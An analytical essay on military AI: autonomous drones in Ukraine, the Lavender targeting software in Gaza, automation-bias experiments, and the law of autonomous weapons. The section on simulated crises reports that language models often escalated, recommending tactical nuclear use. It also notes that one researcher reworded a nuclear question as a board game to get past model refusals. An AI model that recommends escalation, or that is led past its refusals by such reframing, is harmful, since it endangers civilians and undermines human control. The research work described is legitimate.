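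According to RazomUA, Fedorov also called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said that countries that possess them will be protected. He was clearly arguing that competition forces adoption, but the timing of Ukraine's test supports that argument less well. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the test came months before the first reported combat use of the V2U, a Russian self-targeting drone, so Ukraine was not simply copying it. Ukraine may have feared such a Russian drone, or it may have wanted a drone that worked despite jamming.

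### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

The main question about decision-support systems is how carefully people check their suggestions before approving an attack. Israel's army used two such systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 for an April 2024 article that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, an allied armed group.

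The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The article also alleged that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that early in the war officers were allowed to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

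The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The army and the officers contradict each other on whether the software rated people. Otherwise, both accounts could be partly true, because the army described what the rules require and the officers mostly described what happened under pressure to produce targets.

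Ten percent of the 37,000 people on the list is 3,700, but that is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone listed and nobody outside it knows how it defined an error. The software also cannot account for all the civilian harm. People set the number of bystanders a strike could kill, and even a perfectly accurate list would not have protected those bystanders. But if the allegation of 20-second checks is true, having a human in the loop gave little protection against the software's mistakes. Automation bias may make such checks even weaker.

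The United States used AI in a much larger air campaign when it attacked Iran in early 2026. Central Command, which ran the operation, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with helping to reach that pace, but does not explain how. CNBC reported that the military also used Claude.

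A thousand targets a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long officers spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and planners usually prepare a campaign's opening targets long beforehand. AI might have found targets, ranked them, matched them to weapons or only summarised reports, and each use carries a different risk. Central Command's figure also counts strikes without showing how many were correct or how many civilians died. To blame the software for a particular death, an investigator would need to know what it recommended, what evidence the officer had and how long the officer took to check the recommendation.

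### Are tanks, aircraft and artillery finished?

Bondar and Mande estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Fedorov puts their share of strikes at over 95 percent, as reported in Censor.NET's *Former Defence Minister Fedorov announced launch of "Army of Robots"* (2026). He also attributes about 95 percent of Russian front-line losses to drones, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*.

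The main academic case against a drone revolution is *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and two co-authors. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiders and finders. An aircraft survives by avoiding detection, while air defenders try to find it before it finds them. This applies to drones as well as piloted aircraft. In Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, they argue, drones did well mostly where the defenders lacked suitable radars, jammers or the skill to use them together.

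The first months of the full-scale war in Ukraine supported Calcara and colleagues' argument that defenders can stop most drones. Turkish TB2 drones destroyed Russian vehicles and air-defence launchers, then became rare over the front once Russia had organised its defences. FPV drones are a harder test of the argument because they are so cheap that losing nine is worthwhile if the tenth hits a vehicle, whereas each lost TB2 costs millions of dollars. Defenders do stop most FPV drones, but Calcara and colleagues did not anticipate how little that would matter once drones became this cheap.

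Defences are becoming cheap too. Ukraine flies small interceptors, some costing as little as $2,000, against the Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at its cities. Fedorov said in 2026 that interceptors had doubled their kills since the start of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. Ukraine had also more than doubled the number of interceptors it fielded, so each one was probably no more effective than before. Russia has responded by fitting Shaheds with rear-view cameras, air-to-air missiles and now jammers, which give interceptor makers a reason to add onboard guidance too. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have hung about 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

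Oryx, a group that counts equipment losses from photographs and video, had documented roughly 4,000 lost Russian tanks by mid-2025. Heavy losses alone don't make a weapon obsolete, but it becomes obsolete when something else does its job better or more cheaply. The military scholar Stephen Biddle pointed out in 2023 that tanks were destroyed at similar rates in the Second World War, when armies kept building them. In April 2024 the Associated Press reported that Ukraine had pulled its American Abrams tanks back from the front, partly because Russian drones found them too easily, but Ukrainian crews later returned some to combat. Massed armoured attacks now bring very heavy losses because of drones, and both armies often fire tanks from hidden positions instead, but drones have not replaced the tank as a way to move heavy firepower forward under armour.

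Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, 3.3 times as many as in January, Military Times reports. Almost all of them had a human operator. Infantry must still occupy the ground, even after assaults that use only robots, according to *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative* in The Indian Express.

Artillery faces more direct competition, because a drone can do part of its job. The Caspian Post's *Enter the Killer Robots*, which relays a New York Times profile of Fedorov, describes a large drone that substitutes for a 155-millimetre howitzer. But an ordinary shell needs no radio link and flies through fog, wind and jamming that would stop a small drone. Ukraine also turned to drones when it was short of shells, which explains some of the drones' share of strikes. A better-supplied army might divide strikes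 between drones and artillery differently.

Recent wars offer evidence both for and against crewed aircraft. Iran shot down an American F-15E on the night of 2 April 2026, and Bondar and Mande count 155 aircraft in the operation to rescue its two crew members. The loss of a drone would not have required a rescue. Parked aircraft are vulnerable too. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian agents attacked Russian air bases with small drones they had reportedly smuggled into Russia on trucks, destroying or damaging up to 41 aircraft, according to IEEE Spectrum. The operation supposedly took a year and a half to plan, so an air force could not repeat it often. Russian pilots meanwhile continue to drop glide bombs, which are too heavy for small drones to carry, from beyond the range of most Ukrainian air defences.

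This evidence supports officers who say their weapons need new protection and tactics more than it supports those who say little has changed. It does not make a good case for closing a tank school or an air wing.

### The hits that get filmed

Wartime statistics are biased towards drones because drones carry cameras. An FPV pilot usually has video of the hit, while a gun crew firing from ten miles away may never learn what its shell struck. Ukraine also gives drone units points for hits they can prove on video, and the units exchange these points for new equipment, so they have a strong incentive to report successes. Armies publish few misses, so outsiders cannot calculate a hit rate. The people who provide the figures often have something to gain, too. Fedorov, for example, is now raising money for robotics companies.

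Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a data link may leave neither video nor operator logs. Weapons that work better without people may therefore leave less evidence of what they did. Analysts learned about the drones in Zaporizhzhia because some failed to explode and Russia had not encrypted their computers. If Russia corrects both mistakes, similar attacks will be harder to prove, even if they become more common.

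## What experiments and surveys show

Few records exist of how people use military AI in combat. In an experiment, researchers can see what a person believed before a computer gave advice, whether the advice was right, and whether the person then changed their mind. They can also run the same simulated crisis hundreds of times. But participants know that nobody will die as a result of their decisions, so they may act differently than they would in combat.

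### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when there is reason to doubt it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Both can kill people, and the Patriot operators' failure to overrule their system in 2003 shows the danger of automation bias. As an example of algorithm aversion, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

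*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both mistakes among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aeroplane's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised on five clear pictures and learned after each whether they had been right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to answer for each of ten test pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden.

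After most answers, participants received advice and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 percent for those with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If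 they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make soldiers rely on it too much.

The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than it looks from the curve. Changing an answer isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias, because the adviser was right in half of the advice conditions. Few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can't do a task have little basis for judging advice about it, whereas military operators have had at least some training.

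### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians.

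These rates look low partly because they include rounds when the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets had an 8 percent chance of following it and civilians an 18 percent chance. Even 8 percent would be a serious error rate for a force that considers thousands of targets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion is the more common mistake. That conclusion is doubtful because their count seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the algorithm. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing would count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, and four of the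 nine conditions had an algorithm, so about 524 rounds should have included an algorithm's advice, and they counted 516, nearly all of them.

The finding on wrong advice holds despite this problem. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent, so wrong advice probably contradicted the cadets more often. The cadets still followed it less than the civilians did.

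It is unclear why the cadets did better. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for skill in the practice rounds and background in AI. Military training is a plausible explanation, but the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when chatbots had become common. West Point had also made humans and machines its official theme for that academic year. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in return for a little course credit.

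Testing also mattered to the cadets, who changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing than when it had not. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. The civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Commanders should want officers who respond to evidence of testing, but if a force overstates how well it has tested a system, its best-trained officers may trust the system too much.

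The aircraft task cannot show what happens after months with the same software. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that automation bias causes more errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator whose software has been right 500 times has more reason to stop checking than a cadet who sees ten pictures. The task also leaves out errors of omission, such as missing an enemy aircraft because the software raised no alarm.

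Orders can have the same effect as bias. If a commander tells analysts to accept any target the software rates above a certain confidence level, an analyst who follows a bad recommendation is obeying orders. Kahn and colleagues think such orders explain Israel's use of Lavender better than the reports that checks lasted seconds do. Training individual officers would not solve that problem.

### Language models in simulated crises

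Officers may also take advice from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so researchers have begun to test what these models recommend in a crisis. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence that decision by shaping the assessments and options that leaders see.

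In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), language models ran invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for the team's actions. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences, which makes them a poor substitute for real officers.

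In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear power against another model or a copy of itself, in 21 games altogether. Every turn, both sides assessed their opponent and predicted its next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

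In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In open-ended games it mostly held back and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent. It twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, both times because of an accident rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

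The design of the game explains some of this behaviour. Every game had a winner, so a model had little to gain from a compromise that left it behind. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Claude cited the line about opportunity to justify a strategic nuclear threat. Gemini described its unpredictability as a strategic asset, but its instructions had partly assigned it that trait. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effects of other features of the scenarios that included them.

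*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests language models on a crisis reduced to one move. The model advises a nuclear-armed country, Alpha, against Beta, which has no nuclear weapons. If Alpha launches, it wins at once and Beta cannot retaliate. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and there is no mention of civilians. In one scenario, Alpha will win even if it doesn't launch. GPT-5.2 still recommended launching in all 30 English runs of that scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

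Small changes to the prompt had large effects on Sonnet. It never launched when Touchent gave it the same scenario in Japanese. When he prompted it in English, telling it to write out its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. The rate was 37 percent when he told it to write the analysis in Japanese.

Since launching always wins, Touchent's experiment mainly tests whether a model considers a moral objection to launching that the prompt leaves out. Sonnet played 30 ordinary English runs of the scenario where a strike was unnecessary. It launched in one of the 13 runs whose reasoning contained moral words and in 11 of the other 17. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A military user might get around a model's refusals in the same way, perhaps without intending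 to.

### One model, three results

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested a much wider range of situations. International relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers turned into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

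The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. The lowest share was ERNIE's and the highest was GLM's, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. GPT-5.2 was also tested in Payne's and Touchent's experiments, and comparing its results across them shows how much the design of an experiment matters.

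| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used or recommended nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payne, no deadline | Long contest between nuclear powers | 17% of its games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Similar contest that ends on a fixed turn | 100% of its games |
| Touchent, in English | One move, guaranteed victory, no retaliation | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from five options | Under 2% of answers |

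The figures do not measure quite the same thing. A single game in Payne's study offers many chances to use a weapon, and his 17 percent represents only one of six appearances. But the figures differ too much to support a general claim that GPT-5.2 is either peaceful or warlike.

The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers on average) than when they advised the United States (10 percent). Some of that difference may reflect sound strategy, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, much less than Payne's deadlines did.

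The most worrying result for military users is inconsistency. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a crisis prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, the model gave the same answer every time in 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once could not tell that asking again might change the recommendation from a conventional threat to a nuclear one. The results also apply only to the versions tested, which is a problem for the Pentagon, which wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their release.

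Jensen and colleagues did not give the scenarios to people, so these results do not show that the models are more aggressive than officers. Multiple-choice answers also exclude much of what a real adviser would suggest. When the researchers let models reject all the options in a small follow-up, the models did so in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all the scenarios, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or added conditions to them.

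An experiment on adoption would need to give officers a model's advice and measure whether they follow it. If they rejected erratic advice, the danger would be limited, and commanders might soon stop using the model. But if they accepted it as readily as some of Horowitz and Kahn's participants accepted wrong advice about aeroplanes, even a model that rarely recommended using nuclear weapons could lead to disaster.

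### What officers trust

Surveys of officers can help show why they resist AI, though they measure some motives better than others. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has used conjoint experiments, in which each officer reads descriptions of a technology with randomly chosen features. He compares their answers to estimate how much each feature affects trust. In October 2023, he used this method to study trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*).

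Lushenko has also studied trust in battlefield AI, with an experiment that varied nine features of a system, including how the military uses it, what it achieves and who oversees it, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*. In the Brookings version of the article, Lushenko (2024) reports that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a strong rival. Their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

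This looks more like conditional distrust than opposition to technology. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study had similarly mixed views. They were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting, but also more likely to consider it dangerous. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. Good test results would probably do more to persuade such officers to use AI than warnings about falling behind China.

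In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, however, Lushenko (2023) warns that officers may approve systems they do not trust. They might do so because they expect a rival to have the same system, or because a superior wants it. A survey that measures only trust could therefore underestimate how quickly a force will adopt AI.

Ethics may matter too. A survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter 2013) reports that opposition was highest among active-duty troops. This is evidence against the idea that only civilians with no experience of war object to these weapons. Troops might have objected because they thought machines should not kill,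 but they might instead have expected the weapons to malfunction or not wanted a machine to take their job. The survey is also 13 years old and predates most of the systems that soldiers now use.

None of these studies isolates career interest, the motive that historians suspect in the cases of the cavalry and naval aviation. An officer who fears for his branch can sincerely ask for better specifications and more oversight. Cadets are a poor group to test for this motive because they have little invested in any branch. A researcher could instead describe the same drone to two randomly assigned groups of fighter pilots, telling one that it would replace fighter pilots and the other that it would replace artillery crews. If the first group trusted the drone less, self-interest would be a likely reason.

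### Opposition that depends on rivals

Polls usually find that more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, commissioned the best-known international polls from the research company Ipsos. Those polls found that 61 percent of respondents were opposed across 26 countries in 2018, and 62 percent across 28 countries in a poll published in 2021. The campaign has an interest in the result, but Carpenter also found majority opposition in the United States in 2013.

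In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested how firm this opposition was by giving groups of Americans different information before asking for their views. People were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them if the weapons would protect American troops. Horowitz told The Colgate Maroon-News (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*) that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology.

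Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), an article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, objected to the design of Horowitz's experiment. Campaigners had argued that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, a standard that appears in the law of war. A person can find a weapon repugnant and still want it if soldiers would die without it. Horowitz's experiment is therefore better evidence of what voters would tolerate under pressure than of what they consider right. What they would tolerate probably matters more for whether militaries adopt the weapons.

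*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes toward autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people thought these weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. Opposition based on error rates could weaken as the technology improves, or harden after one widely reported accident.

A more recent American poll found, as Horowitz did, that public opinion depends on what rivals are doing. Gallup conducted it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinion shifted when the question said another country was believed to be working on them. "AI-enabled" covers far more than autonomous weapons,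 so the figures are not directly comparable with those from Ipsos.

People who oppose a weapon only until a rival builds it have the same preferences as a state in the assurance game, which would rather wait if the other side waits. They might support an agreement if they believed the other side was keeping it. But a credible report of cheating could reverse their support, and the public usually depends on its own government for such reports.

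The polls also present a rival's programme as fact, whereas voters and officials in a real crisis would have to judge uncertain intelligence. Ukraine's talks about loosening its ban show that a country's stated position can shift when it is under attack.

Armed forces could measure their officers' behaviour without asking them hypothetical questions. Targeting software could record an analyst's first judgment, the machine's recommendation, the time the analyst spent checking it and the final decision. Investigators could then compare those records with what the strike hit. No armed force appears to have published such data, even in a form that would protect its secrets.

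## The legal and moral arguments over human control

Surveys can show how many people object to autonomous weapons, but not whether they are right. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots warned again of indiscriminate attacks, damage to human dignity and unlawful killings for which nobody would be held accountable. Defenders of the weapons reply that the law of war already forbids the worst uses, and that machines might one day spare civilians whom soldiers would kill.

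### A gun truck near a market

Suppose fighters have bolted a machine gun to a pickup truck and are driving it towards a town on market day. A commander 20 kilometres away can launch a loitering munition that searches the area and attacks any vehicle matching its profile of a gun truck. She must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A vehicle is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Much of the evidence that a vehicle meets this test is physical. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both worked in the international law department of the US Naval War College, point out in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that sensors can measure a vehicle's shape and speed, identify its engine type, pick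 up its radio signals and watch it for long periods.

Software that recognises a gun truck may not be able to detect what the people in it are doing, including whether they are trying to surrender. States disagree even about the meaning of a white flag, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Canada and the United States take it as a request to talk, while Belgium and France take it as a surrender. The software might also mistake a trader's pickup with pipes sticking out of the back for a gun truck. Targeting tanks leaves less room for error, because they are military by nature and few civilian vehicles resemble them.

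Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate part of the harm, and American forces already use it to do so from the weapon's precision and blast, the likelihood that people are in nearby buildings, and what the buildings are made of. But that estimate only determines how senior an officer must approve the strike. Someone still has to judge the military advantage, which depends on the circumstances. Destroying an enemy truck brings a far greater advantage if the truck is about to fire on the commander's soldiers than if the enemy is already retreating.

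Schmitt and Thurnher think people could make this decision in advance by setting a ceiling on civilian deaths, such as one for an enemy tank in an intense war. The weapon would hold fire if it calculated that an attack would exceed the ceiling. A low ceiling seems workable, because if the weapon holds fire too often, the commander mostly just loses opportunities to attack. They also expect later weapons to raise the ceiling themselves, for instance when they find several tanks together. That is much riskier, since a mistake would permit more deaths. In either case, the weapon can count only what it detects. It may miss shoppers under an awning, and it is unlikely to predict that the blast will cut off a clinic's electricity. The ICRC counts such indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable.

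Precautions include verifying the target, choosing the weapon and method likely to harm the fewest civilians, and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A munition could take some of these precautions better than a frightened crew, because it can circle until the truck has left the market. But the commander can't cancel the attack if jamming has cut her link to the munition, even if she learns that the fighters have abandoned the truck and a family has taken it. Machines can therefore do much of the recognising, measuring and waiting, but they are poorly suited to deciding what an attack is worth or noticing that the reasons for it have disappeared.

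### How much the existing law settles

The ICRC reaches different conclusions from Schmitt and Thurnher, but both leave the legal judgment to the people who plan and launch the attack. Both also think a commander may have to use a weapon under human control if it would achieve the same aim with less harm to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher even warn that the commander's decision becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after anyone last adjusted it, because daily life in the area may have changed.

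Schmitt and Thurnher differ from the ICRC over how sure a commander must be that an autonomous weapon's strikes will be lawful. They judge her by what a reasonable commander would have done. The ICRC argues that the attack begins when she activates the weapon, so she must ensure that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops. It believes commanders can do this only under strict limits, which it wants a treaty to set. The treaty would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. States could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. They would also have to limit how long and over what area each weapon operates and how many strikes it makes, and ensure that a person can supervise it and switch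 it off.

Under those rules the commander could send her munition after tanks in an empty desert but not after the gun truck, which is a military objective only because of how the fighters use it. Schmitt and Thurnher use the desert example to show that even a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians is not unlawful in itself. They compare such a weapon to the inaccurate Scud missiles Iraq fired in 1991. Iraq could lawfully have aimed those missiles at troops in the open but not at cities.

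The best argument against a ban is that it could lead to more civilian deaths, because an attacker forbidden to use an autonomous weapon might lawfully use a crewed aircraft that harms more civilians. This is a strong objection to banning all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one to the ICRC's proposal, which would still allow many of them. Against that proposal, the objection applies mainly in towns, where the ICRC would prohibit an autonomous weapon even if it harmed fewer civilians than a crewed aircraft, though nobody has published evidence that such a weapon exists.

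Targeting people is harder to defend under existing law. The ICRC argues that sending a swarm against soldiers when the weapons can't recognise surrender might amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so that there will be no survivors. Schmitt and Thurnher note that crews already fire missiles at targets beyond their sight, and that nobody seriously considers those missiles unlawful in themselves. Those crews can't see a soldier surrender either, but they at least choose the place and time of the attack, whereas a drone that searches for individuals may have a surrendering soldier in full view and kill him because it misclassifies his gesture.

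Schmitt and Thurnher also rely on weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires member states to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. They do not usually ask whether an attack would be proportionate, because the answer depends on the situation. The commander's munition could therefore pass its review, and the review would not stop her from launching it at the market. Schmitt and Thurnher accept this and doubt that reviews will hold back autonomous weapons as a class. Most of their case therefore depends on commanders obeying the law each time they launch.

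Their other objection, that a ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, no longer holds. Under the Pentagon's definition it was doubtful even in 2013, because the Harpy had already been in service for years. The ICRC cites the 1868 ban on exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as proof that prohibitions work best before armies use a weapon widely. Ukraine's reported test of self-targeting drones against Russian soldiers suggests that it may soon be too late for an early ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC also concedes that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do, and the same reluctance could defeat a ban on autonomous weapons.

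### Who could fairly be blamed

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths a weapon causes. He then imagines an aircraft that learns from experience, makes its own choices, and deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned that it might choose the wrong targets, or if they could not have predicted what it would learn. Blaming the commander would be unfair because her orders did not determine the aircraft's choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong, much as it is wrong to use child soldiers, whom commanders can't fully control and who are not fully responsible for their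 actions.

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that a person always decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. An operator commits the war crime of an indiscriminate attack if she sends a weapon into a crowded area when it can't distinguish civilians from combatants. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, her superior is also liable if he knew or should have known about the attack and did nothing to prevent or punish it. These rules are enough to assign responsibility in many realistic cases. In Zaporizhzhia, for example, investigators can ask who sent a drone to a civilian petrol station without deciding whether machines can make choices.

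It does not answer Sparrow's own case, in which everyone acted reasonably and the weapon still killed the wrong people. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, argues that an unpredictable weapon may make it impossible to establish one. In a similar example from Homeland Security Newswire, a weapon that adapts during a war mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target. The commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model or the authority that certified it could be responsible, and each could plausibly blame another.

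Sparrow's condition may be too strict, though. A well-made missile can fail and kill a family without anyone deserving punishment, and few people conclude that all missiles are therefore immoral. His argument is more persuasive when failures are numerous enough to predict. If a ministry fields 10,000 munitions knowing that each has a 2 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, it should expect about 200 such hits. The operators intended none of them, so responsibility lies with whoever in the ministry approved that failure rate, but criminal courts rarely examine such decisions.

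Making states liable could fill part of this gap. A state already owes compensation when its forces violate the law of war, whichever soldier was at fault. But an honest mistake may not be a violation, and victims usually find it hard to sue a foreign army. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts", under which states would pay for certain harms even if no individual was convicted. That would help victims and give ministries a financial reason to test their weapons. It would not satisfy Sparrow, because a state can pay compensation without anyone deserving blame for the harm.

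### Dignity and the human killer

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, gave a different reason for concern in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. Even if machines could follow the law, he thought it might be wrong to give them power over life and death, because they have no morality, can't die, and cannot understand what they take when they kill. In a 2012 article, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro compared the decision to kill with a trial. A court must consider the particular defendant's case, and a verdict reached without anyone considering it would be arbitrary even if it were correct. He inferred that people have a duty not to delegate killing to machines.

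The usual reply is that being killed by a human is no better for the victim. Shells and high-altitude bombs also kill people whom nobody has considered individually, and killing someone out of hatred is less respectful than killing them with software. If human control led to more deaths, its defenders would have to justify the additional deaths to the victims' families on the grounds that a person had made the decision.

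This reply refutes the idea that being killed by a human is dignified. It weakens Asaro's comparison less, because a judge matters chiefly as someone who can acquit. A soldier can spare a wounded enemy for a reason nobody wrote down beforehand, whereas a weapon that attacks every adult carrying a rifle-shaped object can spare only those its designers thought to exclude. Mercy is possible but unlikely in modern war because most killing happens at a distance, so the argument supports a limit on targeting people more than a limit on autonomy in general. ESIL also applies the idea of dignity to decisions about people's property, which seems to go too far.

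Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, similarly called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, both on ethical grounds and to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. An appeal to dignity has one advantage over the legal arguments because better sensors don't weaken it. For the same reason, evidence is unlikely to persuade someone who does not share the intuition.

### Whether machines would do better

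Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it could wait until someone fires at it. Arkin cites an American military survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Brown's *Out of the Loop* (2016), which shares its title with an article by Schmitt and Thurnher, also suggests that machines might suit the task better than people. It predicts that armed forces will keep developing these weapons whatever their opponents say.

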